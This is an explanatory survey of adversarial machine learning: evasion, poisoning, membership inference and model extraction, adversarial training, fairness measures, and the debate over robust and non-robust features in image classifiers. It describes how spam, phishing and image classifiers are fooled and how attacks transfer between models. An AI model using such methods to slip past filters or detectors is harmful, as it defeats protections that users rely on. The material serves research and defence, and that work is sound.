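# Why learned features expose AI systems to attack, and when securing them costs fairness or trust

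## Features, attacks and fairness: the basic ideas

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its decision rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Email providers use these programs, called models, to sort mail, and lenders use them to score applicants. An attacker can often change a model's answers without breaking into any computer, either by wording an input carefully or by planting a few examples in the data the model learns from. Adversarial machine learning studies these attacks and the defences against them. Researchers in the field disagree about why learned models are so easy to fool and whether the defences make models less fair or less trustworthy.

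### Features

A feature is a measurable property of an input that a model uses to decide. In the simplest sort of spam filter a person picks the features, for instance the number of times that the words "free", "prize" and "meeting" occur in a message. The message "You have won a free prize, claim your free gift" then becomes three numbers, 2, 1 and 0, and the filter has nothing else to go on. It multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

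score = (1 × free) + (2 × prize) − (2 × meeting)

If the filter blocks everything that scores 3 or more, this message, with a score of 4, goes to the spam folder. The word counts are hand-designed features because a person chose them. The weights are usually learned by an algorithm from old messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. But the filter can use only the features on its list, so a spammer who writes "fr3e" instead of "free" avoids one of the three counts.

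A neural network doesn't need the list. The engineer feeds in the text itself, coded as numbers, and the network passes those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous ones, and the last layer gives the probability that the message is spam. The numbers in between are also features. They are called learned features because training, rather than a person, extracted them from the labelled mail because they helped prediction. One might track something a person would recognise, such as an urgent tone, while another might respond to a quirk of punctuation that a single bulk-mailing program left in the training messages.

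Training consists of adjusting the model's parameters (the weights) to lower a quantity called the loss, which is large when a prediction is far from the correct label and small when it is close. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, an early survey of the security of machine learning, write the target as an average over the n training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

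Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the parameters and L the loss. The sum does not depend on whether a pattern makes sense to people, so the quirk of punctuation counts as much as the urgent tone if it lowers the loss by as much. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) adds that training cannot distinguish desirable patterns from undesirable ones, such as human biases recorded in the data.

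The sum is also an average, which gives attackers a second opportunity. A model can be badly wrong on rare inputs and still get nearly everything right in a test, because the test messages come from the same source as the training messages and so include hardly any rare ones. Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this. An attacker deliberately looks for the rare inputs, which ordinary users send only occasionally.

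### Attacks and security measures

Security specialists sort attacks by which of three properties the attacker wants to break. Integrity means that the system gives the outputs it should. Confidentiality means that information meant to be secret, such as the training data or the model's parameters, stays secret. Availability means that the service works when people need it. A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can influence it or extract information from it. For a spam filter, that includes the labelled mail, the incoming messages, the software that turns text into numbers, and the verdicts the filter returns.

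Evasion is an attack on integrity that alters the inputs to a trained model. If the spammer above adds the sentence "See you at the meeting", the score falls from 4 to 2 and the filter lets the message through, but the reader still sees an offer of a free prize. Researchers demonstrated attacks on linear spam filters, which add up weighted features as this one does, as early as 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Alterations to images can be too small to see. Lohn altered a photograph of a university building in ways that the eye would hardly notice. An image classifier had labelled the original a castle with 85.8% confidence, and it labelled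 the altered version a triceratops with 99.9% confidence.

Criminals often use simple methods to attack AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that collect passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without mathematical optimisation.

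Poisoning alters the data a model learns from. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues designed spam messages that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail. A filter that trains on enough of these starts to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam. In the toy filter, the weight on "meeting" would rise from −2 towards a positive number, and real invitations to meetings would go to the spam folder. This is an attack on availability, since people stop using a filter that loses their mail. Around 2016 attackers tried the opposite, sending millions of emails in an attempt to shift the classifier behind Google's Gmail so that later malicious messages would pass. They could attempt this because Gmail's filter kept updating on newly received mail.

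There is a limit, in theory, to how much poisoned training data a model can tolerate. Papernot and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and Li which implies that no learning method can guarantee an error rate of 10% if the attacker controls more than about 9% of the training examples. Real attacks may need far fewer poisoned examples, particularly when the attacker targets only a few inputs.

Two further attacks target confidentiality. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. A simple version, due to Yeom and colleagues, uses the tendency of models to do better on examples they trained on. If the loss on a record is below the average training loss, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. This can matter even for a spam filter, because a company that trained one on its own correspondence might not want outsiders to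 confirm that a particular letter existed. In a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. Lohn notes that deleting the patient records after training may not be enough, because the model still carries information about them.

In model extraction, an attacker steals a model by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs and training a copy on the pairs. The copy does not have to be exact to be useful. A spammer with a good imitation of a filter can test thousands of wordings on it in private, then send the one that gets through. Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and "black-box" if the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Extraction brings a black-box attacker closer to full knowledge of the model.

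NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) calls a system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. On that definition, a security measure is anything that protects one of these three properties. This includes training a model to withstand altered inputs, screening its training data for poisoned examples, protecting privacy, checking people's identity before they may use a model, refusing harmful requests with filters, and keeping secret how a system works. A definition limited to defences against adversarial examples would leave out several of the measures that people notice most, such as being refused an answer or asked for a passport.

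### Adversarial training

The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training: training a model on attacked versions of its own training examples, with the correct labels attached. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\right]$$

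The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The attacker adds a change δ, of size at most ε (epsilon), to the input x. The "max" selects the change that causes the highest loss. The symbol 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over inputs and labels drawn from the data D, and the "min" selects the parameters θ that make the average as low as possible. When ε is zero, the attacker cannot change the input, and the formula reduces to ordinary training.

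Nobody can compute the worst change exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it. For each training image, they find which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, take a small step in that direction, bring any pixel that has passed the limit back to it, and repeat. They then update the network's parameters using the altered image. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack took seven steps for each image, which is why adversarial training needs so much more computation than ordinary training.

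A model trained this way needs two scores. Standard accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is the share that stays correct under a stated attack. The two can differ greatly. In the same work, an ordinary network for recognising handwritten digits reached 99.2% standard accuracy but only 6.4% robust accuracy against a simple one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.2% standard accuracy. Adversarial training lowered that to 87.3%, but gave a robust accuracy of 45.8% when each pixel could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. These are early results, but Vassilev and colleagues still report that the method usually reduces accuracy on clean data.

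Robust accuracy means little unless the attack is stated with it. The network that scored 45.8% against a twenty-step attack scored 56.1% against a single-step attack with the same limit on each pixel. A stronger attack can only lower the score, so any published figure is best read as an upper bound. The limit ε is also a choice, and a more natural one for images than for text. Adding one word to an email may barely affect its meaning or change it completely, so the defender has to decide which edits count as small.

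### Measuring fairness

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists security and resilience together as one of seven properties of trustworthy AI. The others are validity and reliability, safety, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. The framework is under revision, and its wording on fairness may change because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other things.

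The simplest measure of fairness is the gap in error rates between two groups of people. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) defines equality of accuracy as a gap of zero. Another measure is worst-group accuracy, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes as the lowest accuracy when each group is measured separately. Average accuracy, by contrast, weights each group by its size, so a small group barely affects it.

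Suppose a provider retrains its spam filter and tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 messages, 900 by native English speakers and 100 by people who write English as a second language. The numbers are invented.

| Writers | Messages | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 900 | 810 (90%) | 837 (93%) |
| Second-language writers | 100 | 80 (80%) | 70 (70%) |
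| All | 1,000 | 890 (89%) | 907 (90.7%) |

The new filter raises average accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, but worst-group accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 23. A provider who looked only at the bottom row would see the improvement and miss the decline for the worst-off group. The gap can also mislead when read alone, because the provider could close it by making the filter worse for native speakers, which would help nobody.

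Accuracy also lumps together two quite different mistakes, letting spam through and blocking a legitimate message. Equalised odds, a criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, separates them. Write Y for the true answer (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate), Ŷ for the filter's verdict and A for the group to which the writer belongs. The criterion is

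$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y\in\{0,1\}$$

The filter must have the same true positive rate for both groups (the share of spam, y = 1, that it catches) and the same false positive rate (the share of legitimate mail, y = 0, that it wrongly blocks). A filter that made no mistakes would meet both conditions, so the criterion does not in principle require giving up accuracy for fairness.

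*Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example of a model that fails, with true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 for two groups and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4. *FairBalance* (2021) measures how badly a model fails using the difference in true positive rates, here 0.3, and the average of the differences in true and false positive rates. If the differences keep their signs, this average is only 0.05, because one group has the higher true positive rate and the other has the higher false positive rate, so the differences partly cancel. For a spam filter, the false positive rate probably matters more, since wrongly blocking a legitimate message hurts its writer.

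All of these measures compare groups of people, but much of the research on robustness does not. A class is one of the answers a model can give, such as "spam" or "legitimate", "cat" or "truck". A group of people is defined by a characteristic of the people whom the decision affects. Hardt and colleagues write Y for the class and A for the group, and equalised odds cannot be computed without both. CIFAR-10 has classes of animals and vehicles, but no record of any person. An experiment on it may show that a defence reduces accuracy more for one class than for another, but not whether groups of people would see a similar disparity. The word "group" does not always refer to people either. In Waterbirds, one of the data sets used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), the groups are kinds of bird picture, which differ in the bird and the background.

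A disparity between classes can still become a disparity between groups of people. If second-language writers send almost no spam, a defence that makes the filter worse on legitimate mail will raise their overall error rate more than anyone else's. Equalised odds would not reveal this if the filter blocked legitimate mail equally often whoever wrote it, but comparing the groups' overall error rates would.

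## The view that attacks exploit real patterns in the data

The spammer who added "See you at the meeting" to a scam exploited a pattern the filter had correctly learned, since the word "meeting" really is a sign of a legitimate message in ordinary mail. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make the same argument about neural networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that when a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a dog "cat", it has correctly learned that certain faint patterns go with cats, and the attacker has added those patterns to the photograph.

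If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a defence against adversarial examples has to stop the network from using patterns that help it with ordinary images, so the network will probably lose some accuracy. Much earlier work had treated these examples as malfunctions caused by the very large number of dimensions in an image or by chance quirks of the training sample. On that view, a defender could hope to fix the weakness without losing accuracy.

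### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The argument uses three definitions. Suppose each image x shows either a dog (y = +1) or a cat (y = −1). A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. It might measure how furry the animal looks or respond to a texture that nobody could name. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

A feature is useful if, for some ρ (rho) above zero,

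$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ \ge\ \rho$$

The product y·f(x) is positive when the sign of the feature matches the class and negative when it doesn't. A positive average means that the feature indicates the correct class overall.

A feature is robustly useful if, for some γ (gamma) above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ \inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

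Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to the image, and "inf" (in effect, the minimum) selects the most damaging one. The feature must still correlate with the correct label after that change.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, with ρ clearly above zero, and fails the second for every γ of zero or more. It helps classify ordinary images, but a permitted change to an image can make it point to the wrong class.

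Only the second formula contains Δ, which people choose. Ordinary training uses any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust or makes sense to people, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

### Training images stripped to robust features

The definitions would be idle if real photographs contained no useful non-robust features. To find out, Ilyas and colleagues built new versions of CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes. Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph, so they could not delete the non-robust ones directly. They used a trained network to do it instead:

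1. They trained a network adversarially and took the numbers in its next-to-last layer as its features. Because this network withstands attacks fairly well, those features should be mostly robust.
2. For each training image, say a dog, they picked a starting image at random, perhaps a truck.
3. They altered the truck in 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same numbers in that layer as the dog did.
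4. They labelled the result "dog" and trained a new network on all such images in the ordinary way, without any attacks.

The starting image is chosen at random, so any traces of the truck that remain are unrelated to the label "dog". Only the features that the robust network uses still predict the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in the first step, which produced a "non-robust" training set.

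They tested every network on the original test images and on attacked versions of them. Their limit ε applies to the total change in an image, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so a limit of 0.5 spread evenly over them lets each one change by about 2.3 steps on the scale of 0 to 255.

| Training method and data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
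|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy at the smaller limit from 4.49% to 48.20%, so the training procedure is not the only source of the weakness. This is still far below the 82.48% that adversarial training achieves, partly because the new images look unnatural. In a version of the experiment that started from random noise, the new network's robust accuracy was 62.49% on unseen images processed the same way but 48.27% on ordinary ones, a difference that later critics emphasized.

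### Attacked images with the attacker's labels

In the second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong target class for each training image. They altered the image slightly, within the limit of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to the target class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set would look mislabelled, with clear pictures of cats labelled "deer". They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on the original test images, which were unaltered and correctly labelled.

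The new network scored 63.3% when the targets were random. It would have scored about 10%, the result of guessing among ten classes, if the alterations were meaningless noise that happened to fool one network. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with nine broad classes of animal, it scored 87.9%. Training on the original images gave scores of 95.3% and 96.6% respectively.

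With random targets, a little visible information about the target class could leak into the altered images. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for a small part of the accuracy. A second design avoids the problem by always using the next class on the list as the target, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". A network that relied on the visible content would fit these labels perfectly but call real cats deer on the test. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the animal photographs, which it can only have done by using features that people don't see in the pictures.

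A control experiment supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues generated the altered images with an adversarially trained network, which has few non-robust features to exploit, the network trained on those images in the second design scored only 5.8%. It had learned the visible content instead, and on 65.5% of the test images it gave the shifted answer, such as "deer" for a cat. The effect also held on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had collected later, where the networks trained on random and shifted targets scored 55% and 44%.

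The experiments show that ordinary photographs contain useful non-robust features and that networks learn them even when more visible features are available. They don't show that every attack exploits these features, and Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that. In a published comment, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that use no feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues replied that useful non-robust features are enough to keep a model vulnerable unless training discourages the model from using them.

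### When accuracy and robustness conflict

A year earlier several of the same researchers had worked out a case in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The proof is in Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a simple source of data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each input consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

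$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The strong feature x₁ equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve centred a tiny distance η (eta) from zero, on the side of the correct label. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but their errors cancel in the average, which has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the weak features to get more than 95% accuracy.

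An attacker who can change each number by up to 2η, here 0.06, moves every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong side, which shifts its centre from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then has the right sign about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse it. Under attack, its usefulness, as defined above, falls from 0.90 to 0.84, while that of each weak feature falls from 0.03 to −0.03.

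The theorem covers every possible classifier, however someone trained it. If its error rate on unaltered inputs is at most q, then against this attacker

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,q$$

When p = 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy (q = 0.01) has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

Counting cases shows where the 19% comes from. Suppose there are 10,000 unaltered inputs and the average of the weak features is always right, which is nearly true. The strong feature is wrong on 500 of these inputs, so it disagrees with the weak average there. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make at most 100 mistakes, so it can follow the strong feature on at most 100 of those 500 inputs, or one in five. After the attack, the weak average is always wrong, so it disagrees with the strong feature on the 9,500 inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier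 can't distinguish these disagreements from the earlier ones, so it still follows the strong feature at most one time in five, which gives at most 1,900 correct answers out of 10,000. On the other 500 inputs, both point to the wrong class, and a classifier that predicted against both would quickly reach its limit of 100 mistakes on unaltered inputs.

By the same count, a classifier with 96% standard accuracy can make 400 mistakes and have a robust accuracy of 76%. At 95%, it can ignore the weak features and score 95% on both measures. So in this example, gaining the last four percentage points of standard accuracy lowers robust accuracy by 76 points.

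The conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the distribution the data is drawn from, so more data would not remove it. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise standard accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits. With more examples, this gain disappeared and then became a loss. They also obtained a fairly robust digit classifier without adversarial training, by limiting a linear model to the pixels that correlate well with the label. As they allowed it more pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

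### Why the theorem need not hold for real images

The proof assumes that the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time, and that no combination of features does better under attack. These assumptions don't seem to hold for photographs, since people recognise dogs and trucks with high accuracy even when the brightness of each pixel changes by two or three steps. This suggests that a rule both accurate and robust exists for such images, even if nobody has managed to train a network to follow it.

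Tsipras and colleagues had two answers to this. The first is that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. The second is that even if a perfect rule exists, a network that currently gets its accuracy from non-robust features will lose some accuracy when training removes them. The second answer seems stronger, but it implies that the conflict depends on present training methods, which could change.

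Some theoretical results fit this more modest reading. Ilyas and colleagues themselves described a simple data set on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a non-robust one. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves something similar for a small two-layer network on structured data, where ordinary training learns mainly the non-robust feature and adversarial training strengthens the robust one. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that if the classes are well separated, the permitted changes small and the network large enough, adversarial training has solutions that do well on both clean and attacked inputs, though it doesn't prove that training will find them. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) traced part of the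 lost accuracy to adversarial training's difficulty in learning certain features, and reported that better-designed labels improved accuracy on both kinds of input.

In practice, the loss is much smaller than the theorem's worst case. In the CIFAR-10 results above, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by about 4.4 points and raised robust accuracy from almost nothing to 70.90% at the larger limit. These figures are averages, and the loss may be larger for some classes or groups of people than for others.

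### Why attacks transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another with a different design and different training examples. This is called transfer, and it matters for security because an attacker may not need to extract a copy of a company's classifier. The attacker can instead develop the attack on a substitute trained on similar data.

On the data view, attacks transfer between networks because two networks trained on pictures of the same kinds of things will tend to find the same useful patterns, including the non-robust ones. An attack that reverses those patterns will affect both. If each network had its own random blind spots, transfer would be a strange coincidence. The explanation holds exactly in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, where every ordinary classifier relies on the weak features, so shifting those features fools them all.

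Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation on five network designs. They made relabelled images with one standard network, trained each design on them, and measured how well it then classified ordinary photographs. A high score indicates that the design readily learns the same non-robust features as the original network. The original network's adversarial examples fooled the higher-scoring designs more often. Five designs are not many, and general differences in their quality could produce some of the correlation. But Nakkiran's adversarial examples also fit the pattern. He built them not to transfer, and networks trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images.

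### Do the features help under other training methods?

All of this evidence came from supervised learning, in which a network trains on images with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that a feature might predict labels without capturing anything important about the image. They compared non-robust features with backdoors, meaningless patterns that lead a network to a chosen answer. They argued that a truly useful feature should help even when networks learn in very different ways.

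Li and colleagues therefore built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the procedure described above, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was supervised, and the other three use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar numbers to two altered copies of one picture, masked modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They then added a linear classifier to each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original images. A ratio of 1 would mean that no accuracy had been lost.

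The robust features had a ratio of at least 0.791 under all four methods. The ratio for non-robust features fell to 0.433 under contrastive learning and 0.307 under the worst method. Similarly, attacks transferred well between different supervised networks but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when those networks had the same design. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training.

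This is good evidence against the idea that non-robust features are as fundamental as shapes or colours. It weakens the explanation of attacks less, because Li and colleagues extracted the features from supervised networks, and an attacker who faces a supervised classifier needs only the features that classifier uses. The comparison with backdoors is also imperfect. A pattern planted in the training data predicts nothing in clean photographs, whereas the features in the relabelling experiment helped a new network classify clean test images. The account of transfer does need revising, since the features two networks share seem to depend more on the training method than on the networks' design.

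Li and colleagues also objected to the robust training set. They attacked networks trained on it with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks than Ilyas and colleagues had used. When the attacks could change each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, robust accuracy was 12.37% under supervised training in one comparison and 0.23% under the worst of the four training methods. Training on "robust" images therefore does not by itself make a network robust, and Li and colleagues inferred that the data cannot be the only source of the weakness.

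### Robust and non-robust features overlap

Ilyas and colleagues wrote as if an image contained two separate sets of features, robust and non-robust. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) doubted this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They suggested that a non-robust feature could respond either to a statistical artefact unrelated to the animal in the picture or to a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Such a texture looks like noise when an attacker adds it on its own. They called features that respond to these visible details entangled.

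To tell the two possibilities apart, they trained a network on attacked images with random targets, so that it would learn only non-robust features. They then tested it on images from the robust procedure, which should contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the network would do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10 it scored between 21% and 23%, compared with 10% for guessing.

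Leakage of visible information could explain some of that, so Springer and colleagues repeated the test with shifted targets, where relying on visible content lowers the score. Scores on CIFAR-10 were then only 11% to 14%, which is weak evidence. Scores on the nine classes of animal were 22% to 24%, against 11% for guessing, which is stronger evidence. Because of the penalty for relying on visible content, these scores probably understate the overlap.

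They used entanglement to predict that attacks made on a slightly robust network would transfer better than attacks made on an ordinary one, because robust features would be more alike from one network to another. The attacks did transfer better, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. These targeted attacks largely failed on other networks when they were made on an ordinary network, but succeeded far more often when the source network had received a small amount of adversarial training. Adversarial training was developed as a defence, but it can also help attackers.

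Entanglement means that defenders may be unable to remove the non-robust features without losing others. It also weakens the claim that attacks exploit patterns people don't see, because some of those patterns are fragments of things people do see.

### Where the dispute stands

The relabelling result has held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated it on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. The second figure is about ten points below the original but still well above chance. The debate is now about how much of the weakness such features explain. Crawford and colleagues find that, in ordinary networks, very small changes often exploit a quirk of one trained model, while larger ones mostly manipulate features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes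 a different cause, the way networks store overlapping features.

Crawford and colleagues confirmed the failure of the robust training set. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255, a network trained on the set had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. With a limit of 3, it reached 42.2%, against 3.7% for an ordinary network. But at the larger limit, most of the successful attacks on it manipulated features of the data rather than quirks of the model. Crawford and colleagues explain the failure by entanglement. Robust features contain useful non-robust parts, which ordinary training on "robust" images can pick up again. On this account, the gap that Li and colleagues found reflects how hard it is to put robust features into a data set and isn't evidence of a further weakness.

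The evidence now extends beyond photographs of animals and vehicles. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the relabelling experiment with random targets on five sets of medical images. Networks that had only non-robust features to learn from beat chance on all five. On tissue slides they scored 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%. Mouton and colleagues also measured what happens when the images change for ordinary reasons, such as blur, noise or a different contrast:

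| Images and training | Unaltered test images | Blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary training | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial training | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary training | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial training | 72.60% | 60.90% |

The non-robust features add 10 to 12 points when new images resemble the training images, but they seem to take away more than that when the images degrade. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the damage was artificial, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a hospital. Training on degraded images might also narrow the gap. Even so, a different scanner may not reproduce the patterns, though they are real in the source of the training data.

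Non-robust features may also mislead a model on images that nobody has altered. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For one widely used design, only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140. Across six such comparisons, the images that only the adversarially trained network got right made up between 4.3% and 5.0% of the total. When Zhang and colleagues filtered out the finest detail from the 2,140 images, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. This suggests that fine detail had misled it, but these images were selected because the network got them wrong, so any change in its answers could only help. The results are compatible with the view of Ilyas and colleagues, who required only that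 a useful feature be right on average, because the ordinary network was still more accurate overall.

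## The view that the fault lies in how networks store and combine features

One heavily weighted word was enough to fool the toy spam filter. An image classifier can fail even if all its weights are small, because an attacker can change thousands of pixel values at once and the effects add up. This was an early argument that the fault lies in the model, not the data. Researchers have since found that networks also have blind spots that match no pattern in the data, and that they store so many features that these interfere with one another. If the model is at fault, a network could be easy to fool even without brittle patterns in its training data, and a better-built network might resist attacks without losing accuracy.

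### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with linear models like the spam filter. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging change adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight, so that every term pushes the score the same way. The score then rises by

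$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\,m\,n$$

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the average absolute weight is 0.05 and each value can change by 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, the score can shift by up to 8/255 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. That could move a score from −2.4 to +2.4, raising the probability from 8% to 92% in a standard two-class model. Random noise of the same size shifts the score much less because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight were either 0.05 or −0.05, adding or subtracting 8/255 at random would typically shift the score by only 0.09.

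Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range left the digits readable to people but raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Neural networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. So Goodfellow and colleagues worked out which way to change each pixel to raise a network's loss, and changed every pixel by the same amount, ε, in a single step. With the same quarter-range limit, one network misclassified 89.4% of the digits, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

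The direction of the change mattered as well as its size. Networks trained on digits with random noise added still failed on 86% to 90% of attacked digits, while adversarial training reduced failures to 17.9%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged extending the linear explanation from linear models to neural networks. Many networks are linear only in pieces. The space of possible images divides into regions, and the network follows a different linear rule in each. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its attacked version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This refutes the assumption that the network is linear around each image. It is weaker evidence against the idea that small changes add up, because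 neighbouring regions can have similar rules, and a single step based on the rule at the starting image often fools the network.

The linear argument also does not explain where the weights come from. In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker slightly shifts thousands of weak features, each of which helps to predict the label. An attack that adds up small changes can therefore still exploit real patterns. To show that the model itself is at fault, researchers needed attacks that work without such patterns.

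### Attacks that match no pattern in the data

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks of this kind. He trained one network f as the target, and ten others of the same design from different random starting weights. Then he altered each image x, in small steps, to lower the sum of two losses:

$$L(f,\,x,\,y_{\text{target}})\;+\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,\,x,\,y_{\text{true}})$$

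Lowering the first loss pushes the target network towards a chosen wrong class, and lowering the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the right class. A pattern that really indicates the wrong class would tend to push all eleven networks towards it, so the attack has to avoid such patterns.

Nakkiran tested the attacked images on a newly trained network that had not been used to make them. He also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment with shifted targets, training a new network on attacked images with the attacker's labels. Each pixel could change by up to 8 out of 255.

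| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Network trained on the attacked images: correct answers | Same network: shifted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His attack fooled its target almost as often as the standard one did, but hardly ever fooled another network. The network trained on his images scored well below the 10% it would get by guessing, because it had learned the visible content and therefore gave the shifted answer on most test images. Crawford and colleagues later repeated this test and got 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with shifted ones. The alterations seem to have contained almost nothing useful for a new network to learn.

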